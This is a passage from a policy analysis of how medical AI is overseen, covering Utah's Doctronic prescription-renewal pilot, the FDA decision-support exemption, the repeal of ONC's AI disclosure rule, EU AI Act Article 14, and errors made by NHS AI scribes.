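Critics say that large companies have too much influence over CHAI. Three-quarters of its members describe themselves as industry, and 24% of those are startups, according to slides that CHAI presented in January 2026. The investment firm a16z and others argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic could use the coalition to keep smaller competitors out, according to *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* in Fierce Healthcare.

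Federal officials took up the argument in autumn 2025. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the health department, called the coalition a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He and FDA commissioner Marty Makary attacked the coalition in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, accusing the previous administration of "regulatory outsourcing". CHAI chief executive Brian Anderson replied that its work is voluntary and isn't meant to replace regulation. He also said its 3,000 members include startups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025).

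The officials worried mainly that the rules would be too hard on new companies. Patients have more reason to worry that an industry group will write rules that are too easy on its members. The guidance partly supports that concern, since it presents voluntary reporting as a way to avoid "stifling regulatory burden". But it also advises hospitals to ask sellers how they tested their products and to reserve the right to audit sellers' use of patient data. A group that only wanted to protect sellers would probably have left out that advice.

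The dispute has hurt the coalition. Microsoft and Amazon left, according to DistilINFO, although Anderson said that no healthcare providers had. CHAI has also dropped its plan for "assurance labs", which were meant to test AI products independently. The labs had other problems, including how to protect companies' intellectual property. Without them, the coalition can advise hospitals on how to manage AI but has lost its main way to measure whether the products work.

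### What would count as success

Pooling data should be most useful for detecting faults that are too rare to notice at any one hospital. Suppose software starts making twice as many errors on images from one scanner model, and disagreements rise from 6% to 12%. A hospital that does 20 such scans a month would go from about one disagreement to two or three, which nobody would notice. Across 50 such hospitals, the monthly total would go from 60 to 120.

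The most convincing evidence for Assess-AI would be a published case in which the registry detected a fault before any hospital or the manufacturer did, and radiologists confirmed it by rereading the scans. The college should also publish how many warnings turned out to be false, because hospitals will stop investigating them if most are. Without waiting for a new fault, the college could replay old data from a period when a product had a known problem and see how soon the registry would have issued a warning.

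Certification is harder to evaluate. Hospitals that volunteer are probably better run to begin with, so finding fewer AI failures among them would prove little about certification. The Joint Commission could instead publish what its assessors find, such as how many tools had no local test and how many hospitals had to stop using one. An outside team could also retest some of the tools at the ACR programme's ten pilot sites before the assessors arrive, without telling the sites or the assessors the results. It could then compare the faults it found with those the assessors found.

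## Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has agreed in advance when doctors can stop checking an AI system's decisions before they take effect. In January 2026 the state announced that software from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs before they reach a pharmacy. After that, they check renewals that have already been sent or check only a sample. For comparison, the Swedish trial that removed most second readings of mammograms involved nearly 106,000 women.

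### What the software may renew

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. Controlled substances are excluded, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs.

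Patients prove their identity online and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks these details against a national prescription database, then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. If the database shows a different dose, the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the request to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

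To make this legal, the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients access to their medical records, but patients can still sue.

The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as its named prescriber. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that waiver. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the waiver could protect a doctor who has never seen the prescription issued in their name.

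### How the checking shrinks

The signed agreement reduces doctors' review in three steps.

| Renewals | What doctors check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision | Before the pharmacy gets it |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision | Afterwards |
| All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in advance for each medication group, and the office must approve the move to later checks. In January, Medical Economics (2026) had already reported a threshold of 250 per drug class. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance by the time all the groups have moved to later checks.

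Doctronic has to report how often doctors agree with its software, but the signed agreement sets no minimum. Utah's later pilots do set minimums. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 cases and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses and treats mild acne, needs at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops across hundreds of cases. Two doctors check each of its early prescriptions, and a severe incident brings back full review. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return to full review, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

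### The first five months

Doctors were still checking every renewal in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state published results from the first five months in May. They work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

| Per 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 |
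| Neither the first nor a second doctor approved | 22 |
| Software passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

These percentages come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. *Healthcare AI*, Utah's slides for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

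The first doctor agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97%. The second figure is biased in the software's favor because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only add approvals. Doctronic's 91% would miss the standards for both later pilots, while 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's.

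Both figures also depend on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer would probably also approve the renewal. Unlike doctors checking an AI scribe's note, these reviewers have no memory of a consultation to check the record against.

There is no sign so far that the software has seriously harmed anyone. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its software and doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office has since removed two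 drugs from the list, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. At the time of the update, it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### What 250 error-free renewals can show

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error, such as a renewed blood thinner for someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^250. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

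(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/250 = 1.2%

The same shortcut, three divided by the number of error-free cases, works for any long run.

| Error-free renewals | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, so the table is not a forecast of 1,200 injured patients. But 250 cases are too few to distinguish a very safe system from a fairly dangerous one. Software that made a serious error in one renewal in 200 would have a 29% chance of making none in 250 renewals, but would make about 500 in 100,000.

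A regulator would need about 30,000 error-free renewals to support a claim that the software's error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Software with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. The regulator could allow an error or two but would then need more renewals.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 250 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2.4%, and the number of cases needed rises from 30,000 to 60,000. Reviewers who see hundreds of sensible recommendations in a row are likely to miss some bad ones because of automation bias and the low-prevalence effect.

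The test is also weaker because it counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Ten renewals for one stable patient provide much less information than one renewal each for ten patients.

The cardiovascular class includes about 40 drugs, from statins to diuretics that can upset the body's salt balance. A drug that accounts for 1% of the class's renewals would appear two or three times on average among the 250, and has an 8% chance of not appearing at all. Doctors could therefore stop checking it in advance after seeing it only a few times.

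Doctronic may also change the software after the test. Doctors thought the software was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whose requests are safe, but the cases approved under the stricter settings provide little evidence about those that only looser settings would approve. The state isn't pushing for this change. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

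The best defence of the number 250 is that doctors still review the next 1,000 patients' renewals. If they do so within a day or two, they can phone someone who has taken only a few doses. Protection is weaker after that, when doctors sample only 5–10% of renewals. At 100,000 renewals a year with one serious error per 1,000, there would be 100 such errors, and doctors would see only five to ten of them. The sample would help to estimate the error rate, but it wouldn't help most of the affected patients.

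Utah could learn more from each case by testing the software on invented patients who have a reason not to get the drug. If only 1% of real patients have such a reason, 250 real requests would include two or three chances to make the mistake that matters most, renewing a drug the patient shouldn't get, while 250 invented patients would provide 250. Utah could also use the invented patients to test the reviewers. It would still need real requests to learn how often patients leave out something important.

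### What patients gain

Many people struggle to see a doctor. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a report that all but five Utah counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medication, and says about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, including the cost. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) agrees that the access problems are real, notes that many long-term prescriptions change little, and argues that the pilot deserves to be analyzed rather than dismissed outright.

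Doctronic also argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the software's eight-part assessment may be more thorough than the care it replaces. A fair test would compare the software's serious errors with those in ordinary renewals and count patients harmed by running out of medicine.

However, these are mostly arguments for offering renewals online, and patients can already renew online with a doctor checking each renewal. Removing the doctor makes the service faster and cheaper. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics. If a check takes two minutes and a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the check costs $5, more than the patient pays. The company therefore has a strong reason to end routine checks even if they catch something useful. On the same assumptions, checking 30,000 renewals would take 1,000 hours and cost $150,000,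 which seems affordable for a company that hopes to operate in several states.

### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who keep renewing without that check may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for the current phase, but the board also objected to what comes next. The state and the board have since set up a joint working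 group.

In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gives a more specific reason. Blood thinners on the list can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, and Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. In the same article, Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, attributes resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Some doctors may well have such fears, but Smith's ulcer example is still plausible.

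The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argues that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. Doctronic had a study of 500 telehealth consultations, but the company's own scientists wrote it, and it tested diagnosis in urgent care rather than prescription renewals.

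Mello considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, but she worries about scope creep, in which approval of one limited use soon leads to many others. Utah has already gone beyond renewals with Nolla's acne treatment, and it has authorised a third company, August AI, to renew prescriptions. The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

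Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services, according to Perrone. Doctronic regards its software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think the software also needs FDA permission. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for authorisation.

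## US and EU rules that rely on a clinician's check

Utah waived its licensing rules so that software could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor checking first. Under US federal law, by contrast, companies can sell some decision-support software without FDA authorisation if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The EU also relies on clinicians to check medical AI, but it requires the check on top of its medical device rules and doesn't exempt software from those rules because of it.

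### The four conditions for the US exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers software that supports professionals' decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, if the software meets four conditions. The examples in the table come from the FDA's guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces.

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
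|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images, signals or streams of measurements | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Works with medical information about the patient or accepted reference material | Uses a diagnosis and clinical guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Lists treatment options in order of priority | Advises patients directly, or directs the professional's judgement |
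| Lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Shows the guideline and patient details behind a non-urgent suggestion | Warns of an emergency that leaves no time for review |

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), gives examples of programs that are exempt and programs that are not. One exempt program uses a cancer patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify the patient as belonging to a group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. The doctor can check this by comparing the biopsy report with the drug's label. A program that searches a patient's records for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm is not exempt, because it gives a specific diagnosis and staff who must act at once have no time to examine how the program reached it. Epic's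 sepsis alert seems to fit that description, although the guidance isn't legally binding and the example names no product.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain what the software is for, what information it needs and how they built and tested it. The software should also flag anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. A doctor who learns that the developer tested a tool mainly on younger adults has reason to be careful with its advice about an 85-year-old.

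AI scribes may not need to meet these conditions. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, which has a separate exemption. The UK treats scribes similarly.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and issued another version on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer the clinician a list of options to avoid being regulated as a device, so a tool that recommended one antibiotic was regulated. The FDA now won't enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

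The tool still technically fails the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this leaves the FDA free to change its mind. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how developers should decide when only one option is "clinically appropriate".

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. In 2022 it treated any program that scored a patient's risk of a specific disease as a device. It now gives examples of scores that it doesn't intend to regulate, including one that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need authorisation if it predicted problems in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear where the line falls between those two.

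A list of options at least makes the doctor choose. A doctor given a single recommendation only has to accept it, and must think of alternatives unaided if it is wrong. Suppose a tool recommends penicillin because the record shows no allergies, but the patient mentioned being allergic to it that morning. Penicillin may have been the only appropriate option given the tool's data, and nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to consider another drug. But adding poor alternatives to a good recommendation could cause mistakes too, and it isn't clear how much lists reduce automation bias.

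The FDA now also emphasises avoiding "information overload" and accepts a summary of how the software works, with a level of detail suited to the user. Doctors are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one. But Gonzalez and Newberger expect developers to disclose less than before, and a shorter explanation may leave out a weakness the doctor needs to know about.

### The review that the law assumes

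The fourth condition depends on what the software is intended to do, so a product can qualify if its developer designs it to let professionals review its recommendations, whether or not they do. A product that qualifies is exempt both at a hospital where doctors read the explanations and at one where they click "accept" within two seconds.

In its guidance, the FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether they have met the fourth condition. This is the closest the guidance comes to measurement. Testing before launch can show that doctors understand an explanation, but not that they still read it a year later.

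The exemption makes sense because clinicians are supposed to judge the software's recommendations for themselves before acting on them. If they stop doing so, patients depend more on software that no regulator has evaluated. The exemption still applies, and the FDA may never find out that clinicians have stopped, because the company doesn't have to send it data on how they use exempt software.

The FDA takes automation bias into account mainly for urgent decisions, where it reasons that clinicians lack the time to consider other information. But a doctor who uses several tools can also run out of time on routine decisions. Each tool could qualify for the exemption because its recommendations aren't urgent, even if the doctor doesn't have time to review them all.

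Another law firm, Cooley, complains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That is weak support for a medical rule, but the FDA could now cite much better evidence. Doctors in the Pakistani chatbot trial and radiologists in the German-led mammography experiment both followed wrong advice, and neither group was handling an emergency. If anything, these results suggest that the FDA worries too little about routine decisions.

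### The case for lighter rules

When the FDA issued the guidance, then-commissioner Marty Makary said it was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions Congress never wrote and holding back useful software. According to Covington, developers also found it hard to follow good clinical practice while listing several options for every patient. Gonzalez and Newberger say it seemed almost impossible to disclose as much as the FDA wanted without giving away trade secrets.

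These complaints are reasonable for low-risk tools. A program that reminds a doctor about an overdue blood test would help fewer patients if its developer had to spend a year seeking authorisation, and a doctor who ignores the reminder is no worse off than before. The complaints are weaker for a program that names a diagnosis or a drug, because a doctor might have done better without it.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, agree that the agency has been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether it has now, to some extent, "prioritized innovation over patient safety", and they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. Their doubts are somewhat more credible because their clients benefit from the change.

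Covington, however, doesn't consider the change a fundamental shift. It notes that the FDA presented the guidance as being about AI, but the document doesn't address AI directly. Developers of medical chatbots for doctors, or of software that renews prescriptions, still don't know exactly how the conditions apply to them.

### What clinicians can find out about a tool

The US government is about to remove another source of information that clinicians have had about AI tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified patient record systems, which more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

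Since January 2025, any certified system that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users can see the facts in plain language, on the screen or through a link. In a letter about the plan to drop the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

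The rule covered more than software that claims the FDA exemption. It applied to tools that use patterns in data to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). However, it applied to tools supplied as part of the certified record system (Covington, 2026), so it didn't necessarily help a hospital that bought a tool elsewhere.

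In December 2025, ONC proposed scrapping the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still went ahead with dropping the AI disclosures. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion, and only part of that comes from dropping the disclosures (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

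The disclosure requirement is in force for a few more weeks. HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from some parts that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had listed the earlier date for the change to decision-support tools, so the requirement will have lasted just under two years.

ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that cutting requirements will give developers more time for their customers' needs and make it easier for new companies to compete. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record systems, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

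ONC may be right that the disclosures did little to help doctors treat patients. A doctor whose record system includes ten predictive tools would have 310 facts to read, and few would help with the next patient. But the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed removing it, which left little time to show any benefit. The facts were more useful to the people who choose and test a hospital's tools. If they read that a sepsis model was trained on data from large academic hospitals, they would know to test it carefully in a small community hospital.

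Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts. A large network that buys software for 50 hospitals will probably get it, while a small independent hospital has less bargaining power. Small hospitals are also less likely to test tools themselves, so the change will probably hurt them most. Developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to describe their data and testing, but the FDA now expects less detail from them too.

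### Following authorised devices after sale

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption comes under the FDA's rules for devices, which still apply after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions they learn about. A company may also recall a product, which for software often means correcting it or warning users.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of these (6.3%) to 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing before sale could have found some of the faults.

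Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have launched products too quickly, or they may have had more customers to notice faults. A device that nobody uses won't be recalled, so a lack of recalls doesn't prove that a product is safe.

Recalls and injury reports also miss many of the software errors that clinicians' checks are meant to catch. Suppose software for head scans overlooks 200 bleeds in a year, and radiologists spot 150 of them. Those 150 patients get the right diagnosis, so the radiologists have little reason to report anything. The other 50 bleeds are discovered only if a patient gets worse and someone rechecks the scan. Even then, the hospital may blame the radiologist and never examine the software's output. The manufacturer could hear about very few of the 200 errors.

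The FDA has been looking for better ways to measure how AI devices perform in use. In September 2025 it asked the public how companies and hospitals should measure the devices' performance, detect drift and respond to it. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which again asked about monitoring after sale and also about evaluation before it. Neither document requires companies or hospitals to measure performance.

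In their responses to the discussion paper, groups representing doctors and hospitals say developers should be responsible for a device's safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate it, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in its own response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products and drive away investment. It supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

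That is a sensible way to sort devices, but a device's independence depends partly on its users. A program that only suggests a diagnosis acts almost alone if doctors accept every suggestion. The FDA could ask companies to report how often users overrule a device, although a low rate might only mean the device is usually right. The agency would learn more from a test with planted errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

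The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
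- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

A separate article requires hospitals to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Good software design could help clinicians check medical AI, as an example from blood cancer shows. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma generally requires at least 10% of the cells to be abnormal plasma cells, and experts disagree about borderline ones. Suppose the software examines 1,000 cells and counts 105, or 10.5%, but is close to guessing on 20 of them. The true figure could easily be below 10%. A pathologist who sees only "10.5%" has little reason to look again, but displaying the 20 doubtful cells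 would show the pathologist which ones to check.

The main difference from the US exemption is what follows from the clinician's involvement.

| | US exemption | EU Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the clinician's check | Helps take software out of device regulation | Adds a requirement for regulated devices |
| Treatment of automation bias | A reason to keep regulating urgent tools | Something overseers must be able to stay aware of |
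| Share of errors that clinicians must catch | None set | None set |

Article 14 was due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments to the Act moved the date to 2 August 2028. Until then, the EU's existing device rules still apply. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If legislators adopt that change, Article 14 will affect devices only to the extent that the EU writes similar duties into its device rules.

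A duty to make oversight possible, even when it applies, won't ensure that oversight happens. Gitau argues that automation bias threatens required oversight because pathologists are short of time and an approved system carries authority. They may also lose the skill to judge its output as they hand over routine work. Pathologists might still approve each result without looking, even if their hospital trained them, gave them an override button and displayed every doubtful cell.

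Knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, it affected even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. Gitau recommends showing confidence levels, making it easy to disagree, and requiring doctors to explicitly confirm the AI's recommendations before they enter the record. Some evidence supports showing confidence levels, since warnings that included a confidence rating raised doctors' scores in the follow-up trial. Explicit confirmation looks less promising, because doctors already sign AI-drafted notes that contain errors.

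When an AI system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There is no such rule for medical AI, and requiring two doctors to check every output would defeat the purpose of many tools.

Testing oversight directly would be more practical. The bodies that assess devices could ask companies to plant 100 errors in realistic cases and report how many the intended users catch. If users caught 80, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. People may try harder when they know they are being tested, so hospitals would need to repeat the test during ordinary work. Regulators could require companies to publish the results, which would give hospitals some evidence of whether Article 14's safeguards work. They wouldn't have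 to set the same pass mark for every device, since a missed cancer matters more than a badly worded summary.

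## The UK's AI scribe rollout and its plan for regulation

The UK, like the US, doesn't regulate some medical software as a device because a clinician is expected to review its output. In England this matters most for AI scribes, which are already used across the health service. A national commission has recommended much closer checking of medical AI, and the government has accepted all its recommendations. But most of the new checks would apply only to medical devices, and many scribes don't count as devices.

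### How scribes spread in the NHS

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. It told hospitals and general practices to use products that met national standards for clinical safety and data protection, and to have clinicians review the output. In June it warned that clinicians were using products that didn't comply. A doctor may need only a phone and an account to start using a scribe, so a product can spread before the people responsible for safety know about it.

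In January 2026 NHS England launched a registry of 19 suppliers that certify their own compliance. Some buyers have since signed very large contracts, including one that covers 10,000 clinicians in Leicester and Northamptonshire. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 different scribes were in use across the NHS in England by the end of August. More suppliers may have joined the registry since January, and one supplier can sell several products, so these figures don't show how many of the scribes were unregistered.

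In a contract that large, even rare errors add up. If each of the 10,000 clinicians used the scribe for five notes a day, it would produce 50,000 drafts a day. If 1% of those contained a dangerous error and clinicians caught 80% of them, they would together still sign 100 dangerous notes a day.

### What self-certification covers

A supplier that certifies itself declares that its product meets the national requirements. One of these is a safety standard called DCB0129, which requires the supplier to list the ways the product could harm patients, record what it has done about each, and have a clinician oversee safety. The list might include "scribe replaces a drug with one that has a similar name", with the safeguard "clinician reviews the note before signing". This safeguard depends on clinicians noticing the swapped drug, but a supplier could list it without measuring how often they do.

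A companion standard, DCB0160, requires each hospital or practice to assess the risks again for its own setting. Each one must also assess privacy risks, train staff and watch for problems once the scribe is in use. A large hospital usually has people who can do this, but a practice with four doctors probably doesn't.

Much of this work is duplicated. England has roughly 6,000 general practices. If each spent 20 hours assessing a scribe, the total would be 120,000 hours, or a year's work for 67 full-time staff. A national team that spent 500 hours on each of the 27 products would need 13,500 hours. Practices would still have to check some things themselves, such as whether the scribe copes with their patients' accents, but a national team could check the suppliers' evidence once for everyone. With a self-certified registry, each careful practice has to check that evidence itself.

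Some suppliers also test their products after launch. Accurx says it reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes every month and that clinicians sign off every note, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The monthly review is more likely to miss rare errors if the sample is small. If a scribe made a dangerous drug error in one note in 1,000, a monthly sample of 500 would contain no such error about 61% of the time. To learn whether clinicians are catching errors, Accurx or its customers would also have to compare the sampled drafts with the signed notes.

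### Why many scribes aren't medical devices

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, published guidance in August 2026 on scribes, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology. Under the guidance, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a product isn't regulated as a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes, with a clinician reviewing the output. The MHRA says that some other scribes do qualify as devices, so Stanciuc's statement that none is regulated as one is too broad. A scribe that also proposed a diagnosis would probably qualify.

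NHS England's 2025 guidance had been stricter. It said that a scribe would probably be a medical device if it used generative AI to summarise a consultation.

The MHRA's position has some merit. Doctors have long dictated letters for secretaries to type and been expected to correct the mistakes. Putting scribes in Class I, the lowest-risk class of devices, would also add little checking before sale. *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2026) explains that makers of low-risk devices declare for themselves that they meet the rules, while independent bodies assess riskier devices.

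Device status would make more difference after sale. Since June 2025, device makers have had to plan how they will monitor their products, investigate and report serious problems, fix them and inform customers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). A hospital might find, for example, that a scribe sometimes drops the word "no" before "known allergies". If the scribe is a device, its maker has a legal duty to investigate and tell other customers. Otherwise, those customers have to rely on their contracts, the NHS safety standards or the supplier's goodwill.

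The MHRA's position also depends on the clinician who signs the note, but other people use the note too. An emergency doctor who reads it six months later wasn't at the consultation, so they can't check it against memory. If the first doctor missed an error, later ones may treat it as fact.

The guidance advises users to consider what information and practices they need to deploy these scribes safely. This is reasonable, but it leaves each hospital to work out what those are.

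### Errors that patients found

Later that month Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc describes several cases. One patient was told they had demyelination, a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had left out the first word of "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

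A doctor who read the Prozac note carefully soon after the visit should have noticed the mistake, so being at the consultation doesn't guarantee that a doctor will catch even an obvious error. Healthwatch says patients are often the ones who notice. When a patient finds a mistake in a finished letter, either the clinician missed it when reviewing the letter or nobody reviewed it.

These cases don't show how often scribes make such errors or whether records have got worse, because Healthwatch collected examples and didn't check a random sample of notes. There could be many more errors than patients notice. Many people would spot a drug they have never taken, but few would know that a dose was wrong or that advice to repeat a blood test was missing. In one of Healthwatch's cases, a summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

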